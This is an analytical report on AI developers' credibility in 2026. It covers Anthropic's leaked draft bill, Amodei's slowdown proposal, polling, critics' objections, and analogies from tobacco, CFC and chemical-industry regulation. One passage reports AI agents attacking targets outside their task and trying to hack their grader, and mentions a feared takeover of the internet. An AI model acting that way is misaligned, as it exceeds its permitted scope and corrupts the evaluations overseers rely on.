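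Anthropic gave 5% of its stock to the public benefit fund. This was expensive, but shareholders could give the money away without changing how the company trains its models or lobbies Congress.

Together, these acts make it hard to argue that Anthropic only pretends to care about safety, but they are much less useful to an ally deciding whether to support its next bill. Encode can learn what Anthropic's lobbyists will accept on preemption from the draft, even if it cost the company nothing to write, but not from an expensive refusal to sell to China. Amodei's method of comparing totals also lets sacrifices in one area make up for a weak proposal in another, but an advocacy group working on a particular law has to deal with the effects of that law.

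Amodei's other argument was that much of what Calvin criticised followed from Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, the theory that a leading company can raise standards by showing rivals that responsible development is possible. The theory may well be right, and Amodei says that rivals have copied practices after recruits praised them. But it can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead, including expansion, secrecy and a weak bill that protects the company from its own government. An ally who accepts the theory still needs some way to tell when Anthropic has gone too far.

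### What happened to the alliances and the bills

Advocates' anger at a company does not prove that their alliance with it has broken. In the quoted objections, Encode, LawAI and AVERI criticized the text of the bill, and none of them said it would stop cooperating with the company. Calvin gave reasons for his criticisms and named the provisions he objected to. Amodei thanked him, called his criticism constructive and agreed that some of the examples he gave were mistakes. By contrast, OpenAI had responded to Calvin with a subpoena the year before.

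Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's public position on preemption was closer to the advocates'. On 30 November, Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability.

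The criticism probably contributed to this change, since Cimino had promised to revise the same part of the bill within days of the leak. It was not necessarily the main cause. In 2025, Amodei had publicly opposed preemption without federal rules, so he was partly returning to an older view. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Democrats had also won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections, which made a bill that overrode many state laws less likely to pass.

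Some of Anthropic's critics continued to engage with it. Mowshowitz, who had called the draft unacceptable, strongly agreed with Amodei on both preemption and liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Kokotajlo, commended Amodei for publishing his views. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group called the essay a step in the right direction but seriously disagreed with it, especially over whether to pause AI research and seek an agreement with China. The group would have had these policy disagreements even with a company that had acted consistently.

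Advocates can support Anthropic on one bill and oppose it on the next, so the leak may have changed the conditions they set for working with the company more than the number willing to do so. A group that once relied on the company's public position to judge its lobbying now has good reason to ask for the draft text before endorsing it. Such requests would slow joint campaigns and make them harder to keep confidential, but nobody has measured either effect.

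The leak had no visible effect on the FRONTIER Act, which was still before Congress in October, when advocates were comparing it with Anthropic's draft. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress takes office in January and must be reintroduced. Anthropic had shared its draft with only a few congressional offices, and Amodei's November essay outlined principles rather than presenting a revised bill. Advocates therefore had a stronger public statement from the company, but no revision yet of the legislative wording that had caused the dispute.

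## Did distrust block the slowdown that developers proposed in 2026?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI developers to slow down, and within nine hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company had endorsed the idea. Three days later Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, predicted that distrust of these companies would prevent swift oversight. As Olson expected, Congress had passed no law on the pace of development by early December. But Congress is often slow, and some reasons for opposing the plan had little to do with trust.

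### How far Americans trust AI developers

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four Americans said that technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm from AI. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), which drew partly on July polling in closely contested congressional districts, found that people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. Surveys in Europe produced similar results, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026).

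It is less clear whether trust has fallen, because pollsters who repeat a question usually ask about AI rather than its developers. In April 2025 and March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how often they could trust information generated by AI. Of the 1,397 adults who answered in 2026, 76% said "only some of the time" or "hardly ever" (Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*). People may give this answer because chatbots make mistakes, whatever they think of OpenAI's promises. In the same poll, 76% thought companies were not transparent enough about how they used AI (The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*), but that question could cover a bank or an employer as well as a developer.

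On one measure, trust in AI has barely changed. In July 2026, researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults online and found that about 46% were confident in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same share as in late 2024 (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*). The share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%. The researchers did not choose participants at random, but they weighted the answers to match the population.

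These surveys did not cover officials, so the statements and actions of legislators and the White House are the best evidence of what they thought of the developers.

### Other reasons for distrust

Even where distrust has grown, broken promises are only one possible cause. People who fear for their jobs would still worry about a developer that had kept every promise. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in which people thought that high earners and technology companies would gain more from AI than low-paid workers, who might lose their jobs.

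Partisanship also affects confidence in AI. Rutgers University reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups had seen the same companies break or revise the same promises. If that conduct had been the main influence on confidence, the two parties should have moved in the same direction.

Trust in information from federal agencies followed a similar pattern. The share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in it rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%, according to AP-NORC (2026). Donald Trump returned to the presidency in that period, so many people's answers about AI may partly reflect their views of his administration. Distrust was also not limited to AI, since trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% to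 16% among all adults.

Inconsistency may still have done harm. To measure its effect, researchers would have to ask people about a developer before and after telling them that it had broken a promise, much as Attari and colleagues did with climate scientists.

Distrust of developers did not turn the public against slowing down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults taken in late September, after Amodei's essay. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Republicans, 54% thought it was developing too quickly. A Fox News poll in January had put the share who thought AI was moving too quickly at 59%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the YouGov poll reported in May put it at 71%. These polls used different samples and wording,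 so they do not show a trend. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people wanted development to slow rather than stop.

Some people may support a slowdown because they distrust the companies. A person who thinks a driver is careless has good reason to want a speed limit, even one the driver proposes. Finding a trusted enforcer for the slowdown is harder, since 39% of the adults in Labow's poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. If distrust blocked the slowdown, it was probably distrust among officials, investors and rival companies.

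### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute made a similar proposal in March 2023, in an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk signed it and founded xAI the same year. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk did not break the letter's terms. But a pause by the leading companies would have helped a newcomer catch up, which made his signature a weak signal of concern about safety. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That overlooks the 2023 letter, although most of the pressure for it came from outside the companies.

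In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought developers would have had no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying these dangers in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he wrote, models could do these things, and researchers could learn a great deal from them.

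Amodei's explanation for changing his mind is reasonable, and he gave it openly, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and a pause might have made it harder for the company to raise money. By September 2026, critics thought Anthropic was ahead. Effron and colleagues found that observers forgive people who break a rule and later adopt it if those people seem to have learned something. Readers of Amodei's essay had to decide whether he had learned that AI was dangerous or that slowing down now suited his company.

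### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for acting. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet. He said less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

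His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

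Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, and OpenAI did the same, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This was a limited form of unilateral restraint, because admitting evaluators does not slow a company down, though they can expose one that goes too fast.

Rivals expressed support surprisingly quickly. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale may have meant giving up more than posting a supportive message did, although a company may have several reasons for the delay.

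The companies also had a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Companies could fear both their own models and Congress, so the endorsements are weak evidence of which fear mattered more.

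### Objections to the plan

Much of the criticism concerned money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Olson reported that it hoped to raise $100 billion. Critics found this hard to reconcile with a warning about catastrophe. The sale on 19 November raised about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The timing can also be read in Amodei's favour, since a company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to propose limits on its own growth while preparing to sell shares. Global markets dipped on the first trading day after the essay.

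Other critics argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could protect their lead from competition. They included the investors Bill Gurley and David Sacks, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. Companies that use or sell cheaper open models worried that if China refused to slow down, the United States might restrict Chinese models, on which some American businesses depend. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft had embraced open models, so they had commercial reasons for concern regardless of how Anthropic had behaved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News.

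Critics also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei had suggested METR, but according to Olson, its financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to some competitors. Many safety organisations employ former staff of the companies they study and accept free access to those companies' models.

The argument about China was the hardest for Amodei to answer, because he accepted much of it. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. A simple calculation shows how strict this limit is. Suppose that American developers are *L* months ahead and that both countries progress at the same speed until the Americans slow to a fraction *s* of it. Their lead then lasts for

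*L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

If the Americans have a six-month lead and slow to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 6 ÷ 0.25, or 24 months. In that time they complete 18 months' worth of progress, so they gain six months for safety research. If they slow to half speed, the lead lasts only 12 months, but they again gain six. At any reduced speed, the total delay by the time China catches up equals the original lead.

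Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". If America's lead over China is shorter than that, he would need Chinese cooperation or a way to hold China back, which helps explain why he wanted to keep export controls on chips. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, as American agencies believe, they would also slow down when there was less to copy.

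Only Sacks's objection dealt directly with consistency. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was another bid for regulatory capture. He ignored the competition defence, but his challenge was reasonable given that the companies had described the danger as months away.

### Sincerity and the right to set the rules

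Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that governments should not let Amodei design the rules. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argued that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any of them once it became inconvenient.

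Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them and can fine banks that misbehave. Karpf's main point was that evaluators without such power would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He expected that evaluators who were paid much less than Anthropic's own staff would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He also cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had argued that the commission could already enforce the law against AI companies more aggressively.

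Karpf overstated his case when he wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. In his essay, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every leading developer and to support any agreement on pace. But Karpf was right that even a company with good intentions is too close to its own interests to make the rules. The draft bill that leaked a month later gave his readers a concrete reason to agree, because it included limits on the government's power to block models.

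His argument also suggests that developers who follow the rules they advocate may look more self-interested for doing so. Karpf complained that Amodei wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic had already adopted. Because Anthropic had adopted them, Karpf could say that the law would burden its rivals more than itself. If it had not, critics could have called it a hypocrite.

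Some commentators went much further than Karpf and called the warnings a corporate plot. Some said companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Others said companies want to distract people from present harms or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. Scott Alexander, who has blogged about AI risk for many years, replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

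Alexander pointed out that many experts with no stake in these companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up shares worth millions of dollars, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Alexander also showed that Amodei held these views before he had a company to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. Alexander also argued that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business strategies.

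His evidence about Amodei's history is persuasive, since nobody could have planned in 2013 to protect the market share of a company founded in 2021. The survey is weaker evidence on this point because it shows that concern is common among researchers but is little help in explaining why a particular executive repeats it. The motives of people who warned about AI before joining the industry may also have changed once they had shares to sell.

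Alexander and Karpf hardly disagree. Alexander defended the truthfulness of a warning, while Karpf doubted whether the person giving it should write the law. A legislator could accept both arguments and conclude that Congress should slow AI down under rules Anthropic did not draft.

### The government, the courts and the November models

Trump rejected the warnings almost at once, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Reuters reported that by early November he was willing to accept "guardrails" that did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed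 "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

His administration nevertheless moved towards parts of the plan. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. These measures show that distrust did not prevent all cooperation, although neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

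On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers would need more evidence to win.

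Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawsuit gives the competition defence unusual support. If the companies had kept their word and visibly slowed down together, they might have increased their legal risk by giving the subscribers the evidence they need of an agreement.

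The companies kept releasing models. On 9 November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In a test of real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of them, about twice the share for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month.

A release does not in itself break the companies' promise, since Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" and Altman had said only that it should be slower than it otherwise could be. But it could easily look like hypocrisy to people who had read in September that the industry was slowing down. Outsiders cannot see how fast a company would have gone without the promise, so a developer could work at full speed and claim that it could have gone faster. Until the companies name a rate, or let evaluators report one, it will be hard for them or their critics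 to prove whether they are keeping the promise.

Anthropic did more to meet Sacks's challenge in November, when it paused releases and delayed training. In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced AI in general. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, according to Parekh. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

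In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Safety advocates' reactions were more mixed, but even Mowshowitz, who agreed with parts of Amodei's essay, objected to Anthropic's whole strategy. He argued that even if Anthropic's example raised safety standards, its progress pushed others to race towards superintelligence, and that its best standards were "woefully inadequate".

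### How much of the resistance came from inconsistency?

One way to separate the causes is to ask which objections would remain if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk had kept every promise.

| Objection | Would a perfect record have removed it? |
|---|---|
| China would catch up | No |
| A joint slowdown might break antitrust law | No |
| New rules would protect the leaders' position | Mostly not, since the leaders would still gain |
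| Anthropic was about to sell shares | Only if it had postponed the sale |
| The evaluators had ties to the developers | Only partly, since the ties would remain |
| The companies would not slow down unless forced | Largely |

The objections about China and competition mattered most to the people with the power to act. Trump said he opposed a slowdown because of China, and Sacks had dismissed regulation as regulatory capture many times before September. Businesses that rely on Chinese models wanted to keep using them. These positions rest on interests and on beliefs about markets and national power, so a better record at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have changed few of them.

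Some critics trusted Amodei's motives and still opposed the plan, so their opposition did not come from the doubts about sincerity that inconsistency is supposed to cause. Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but opposed giving him a role in setting the rules. Olson reports that Gavin Baker, a technology investor, also thought Amodei was surely sincere but did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". Two commentators cannot represent everyone who opposed the plan, but their objections show that convincing people of Amodei's sincerity would not have been enough.

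Past conduct did affect some judgements. Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but would not say the same of Altman or Musk, even though Altman was the one who had postponed a share sale. Karpf also predicted that Anthropic would revise inconvenient commitments, and its decision in February to drop its promise to pause made that prediction more plausible. Sacks's dare would have had little force against companies that had already slowed down at their own expense.

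The developers' inconsistency therefore seems to have been a secondary obstacle. It made the proposal easier to dismiss and gave people who opposed it for other reasons a respectable public argument. It may have mattered more to members of Congress who had no firm view on China or regulation and had to rely on the companies' account of the danger, but nobody has measured how many such members there were or what they concluded.

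## What happened in other fields when inconsistent actors called for rules?

A cigarette maker, a chemical company, a trade association and the US government have all promoted rules that conflicted with their own records. Their campaigns have had decades to succeed or fail, so they can show how inconsistency affects a rule over time. The AI developers' call for a slowdown was less than three months old in early December 2026, which is too recent to show this.

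### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

Tobacco companies routinely denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. Philip Morris worked through trade associations and other businesses to fight Massachusetts rules on ingredient disclosure (*Hiding in the Shadows*). When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the industry in March 2000, and soon afterwards Philip Morris began publicising its support for FDA regulation.

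Philip Morris's positions were technically consistent, since it had argued in court that Congress never gave the FDA the power to regulate tobacco and now asked Congress to grant it. But McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, drew on about 3,000 internal documents and concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its image. In a poll it commissioned in March 2001, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50% to 35% once they knew it supported FDA regulation. Its focus groups found business motives more believable than moral ones, so the company talked mostly about stability and predictability.

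Philip Morris wanted regulation but opposed picture warnings and any FDA power to eliminate nicotine. Its 2001 policy paper left out one of its main demands, to keep a 1965 clause that preempted state warning labels and, as courts read it, some lawsuits against the industry. When a senator's staff drafted a bill that would repeal the clause, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. Anthropic's leaked draft also went further on preemption than its public statements had, but Anthropic promised within days to revise it.

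The company also hoped to divide its opponents. TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise* quotes an internal plan to "drive a wedge between various anti groups". In 2001 four leading health organisations criticised a bill that Philip Morris secretly favoured. Three years later, they and Philip Morris endorsed a compromise. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2008) describes it as the product of long negotiations to balance the two sides' interests. The alliance was uneasy. When a Philip Morris executive said the company had "partnered" with the health groups, they wrote to demand that it stop using the word.

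By April 2009 more than 1,000 groups supported the bill, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Congressional Testimony and Materials*. Others in public health were appalled. Landman's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009) reports that Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians called it "a big gift to Philip Morris", and that Alan Blum, a doctor who studies tobacco, suggested renaming it the "Marlboro Protection Act". The bill also split the industry, according to Roll Call's *A Smokin’ Debate Set on Tobacco* (2009). Philip Morris had earlier recognised privately that its rivals' opposition made the company look more reasonable.

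Legislators evidently did not need to trust Philip Morris to pass a law it supported. Congress passed the law that June, by 79 votes to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House (*Call to Action*). Three weeks earlier, an appeals court had upheld a ruling that Philip Morris and other companies had broken racketeering law by knowingly deceiving the public.

It is harder to say who won. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) lists large picture warnings, limits on marketing to young people and greater freedom for states to restrict advertising among the gains. But the FDA could reduce nicotine, not eliminate it, states lost most of their power over the product itself, and the industry got non-voting seats on the committee that advises the FDA on tobacco science. Glantz and his co-authors argued that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends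 to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris led the market. They also thought advocates could have got more after the 2008 election. That is plausible but impossible to check, and a more restrictive bill had failed in the Senate in 1998.

The vote did not settle whether cigarette packs would carry picture warnings. Cigarette companies sued, and a court struck the warnings down in 2012. The FDA finalised new ones in 2020, but further lawsuits were still delaying them in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

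The comparison with AI fails because nobody needed the tobacco company's word that smoking was dangerous. By 2009, independent scientists had established that smoking kills, and lawsuits had forced the industry to release millions of pages of its own documents. But if legislators stop believing AI developers, they lose information about AI's dangerous abilities that they cannot easily get elsewhere.

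### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the theory, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. Over the next decade it lobbied against further restrictions and cut back its research on substitutes.

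In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use in industrial countries by the end of the century. Early in 1988 three American senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise. Its chief executive, Richard Heckert, replied in March that the evidence did not justify stopping. Later that month a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

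The senators could press DuPont to keep its old promise, but the company had refused them only weeks before it gave in, so the new evidence probably mattered more. Money mattered too. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was developing substitutes that would cost several times as much as CFCs. Few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1997 the researchers James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont had backed regulation because it stood to profit.

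DuPont's support was therefore weak evidence of sincerity but good evidence that the rule was feasible, because a company that knew the chemistry as well as anyone was betting that it could replace CFCs. Its support also meant that the treaty's opponents lost their most important ally.

The Montreal Protocol worked. Governments tightened it several times, and industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

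AI developers have no equivalent of the new refrigerants. DuPont could sell customers a different chemical that cooled a refrigerator just as well, but nobody knows how to build a model with all the useful abilities of the most advanced systems and none of the dangerous ones. Restraint would also cost a company such as Anthropic far more than 2% of its revenue, since advanced models are its main business. Scientists also cannot find a secret training run by testing the air, which is how they detect CFCs. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again.

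### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Nash observes that trade associations usually impose environmental codes on their members only when the public distrusts the industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association imposed such a code in October 1989, when it created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

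Members had to follow ten principles and six codes that together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but set no target for the reduction. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never had.

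*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether this worked. It used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The study compared members, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, with the other companies in the industry.

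A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of methanol, so they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They also had to allow for the fact that big factories pollute more than small ones. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, then calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

A positive score meant that a facility was dirtier than others of its size and type. Each company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities given more weight, and its improvement was the change in that average from one year to the next.

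Companies that were members in 1990 tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more for their size and sector. They also improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. After adjusting for size, initial emissions and other differences, the researchers estimated that members' yearly improvement was 0.045 points lower than non-members' (standard error 0.014), a small gap equal to about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement.

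Membership may not have caused the gap, since members could have differed from other companies in ways King and Lenox did not measure. They therefore ran a second analysis that compared each company only with itself over time. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the result was no longer statistically significant. The estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

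They also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. One possible explanation is that Responsible Care drew public attention away from its members and towards companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured only toxic releases, while the codes also covered areas such as emergency planning and transport.

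American nuclear power companies did better with a similar scheme. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs well-informed outsiders to impose penalties.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme. Outsiders seem to have strengthened the industry's rules by documenting that members' conduct did not match them.

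Responsible Care is the closest of these cases to the voluntary commitments of AI developers, which also let companies set many of their own targets and judge their own progress. But nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI. No law makes developers report dangerous behaviour in a common format, the way factories must report emissions. The study would also have almost no comparison group, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and most of them have signed the same pledges. And a developer's yearly record would be a weaker guide to harm than a chemical plant's yearly emissions, because the developer could have a clean record for years before one catastrophic failure.

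### States accused of double standards

Governments often demand that others obey rules they themselves have broken. In a 2009 article on the United States as the only superpower, Martha Finnemore argued that even a dominant state cannot always force others to cooperate. It needs them to accept its power as legitimate, so it claims to serve values they share and works through international institutions. These values and institutions then limit what it can do. When they conflict with its interests, it is tempted to break the rules while still professing them, and governments that notice become less willing to follow its lead.

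Finnemore did not think states should always avoid hypocrisy. A government has to reconcile conflicting values, and one that breaks a rule while professing it at least concedes that the rule is right. Renouncing the rule openly might do more damage. In 2013 she and Henry Farrell added that America's allies had often known about its double standards but found it convenient to ignore them, until Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance and they no longer could. Anthropic's allies were in a similar position when its draft bill leaked. They may have suspected that it would accept a weaker law than it advocated, but once the text was public they had to respond.

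A government under criticism can exploit its critic's record. In May 2021 Belarus forced a passenger plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia replied that in 2013 American pressure had forced a plane carrying the president of Bolivia to land because officials wrongly believed Edward Snowden was on it. Answering criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct is often called "whataboutism", a version of the *tu quoque* argument.

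In an experiment in August and September 2021, the political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin showed 2,452 American adults two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a government held refugees in brutal conditions and planned to deport them. The offender was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In both stories, the United States condemned the conduct and threatened punishment.

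Participants then read one of five replies, also chosen at random. The accused government declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or pointed to American misconduct that was recent and similar, old and similar, or unrelated (the torture of suspected terrorists). The table shows the change in percentage points compared with "no comment".

| American conduct mentioned | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
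|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | −18 | −10 |
| Old and similar | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated | −7 | No significant change |

The reply had about the same effect whether it came from Germany, an ally, or Russia, an adversary. This may be because participants were learning something about their own country that was true whoever said it. In the story, independent fact-checkers had confirmed the claim. In a real dispute, many people would doubt the claim, so the effects would probably be smaller.

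Chow and Levin estimated why approval fell. They attributed about 32% of the fall to doubts that the United States was genuinely committed to the cause, 12% to doubts that it was the right country to police others, and 5% to a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. These shares depend on strong statistical assumptions, but doubt about US commitment was clearly the largest of the three.

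In January 2022 Chow and Levin surveyed another 3,200 adults to see whether the American government could repair the damage by responding to the charge. In the election story, approval stayed about as low as if the government had said nothing, whether it dismissed the charge as a distraction, said that it interfered in elections only to protect democracy, or said that it had reviewed its policies. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees reduced the damage by 8 points, and admitting the problem while describing improvements reduced it by 11. Chow and Levin suggest that responding helped more in the refugee story because the United States has more credibility on human rights to begin with. The wording may also have mattered, because the government said that it had already taken measures on refugees but claimed only a review and a commitment to do better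 on elections.

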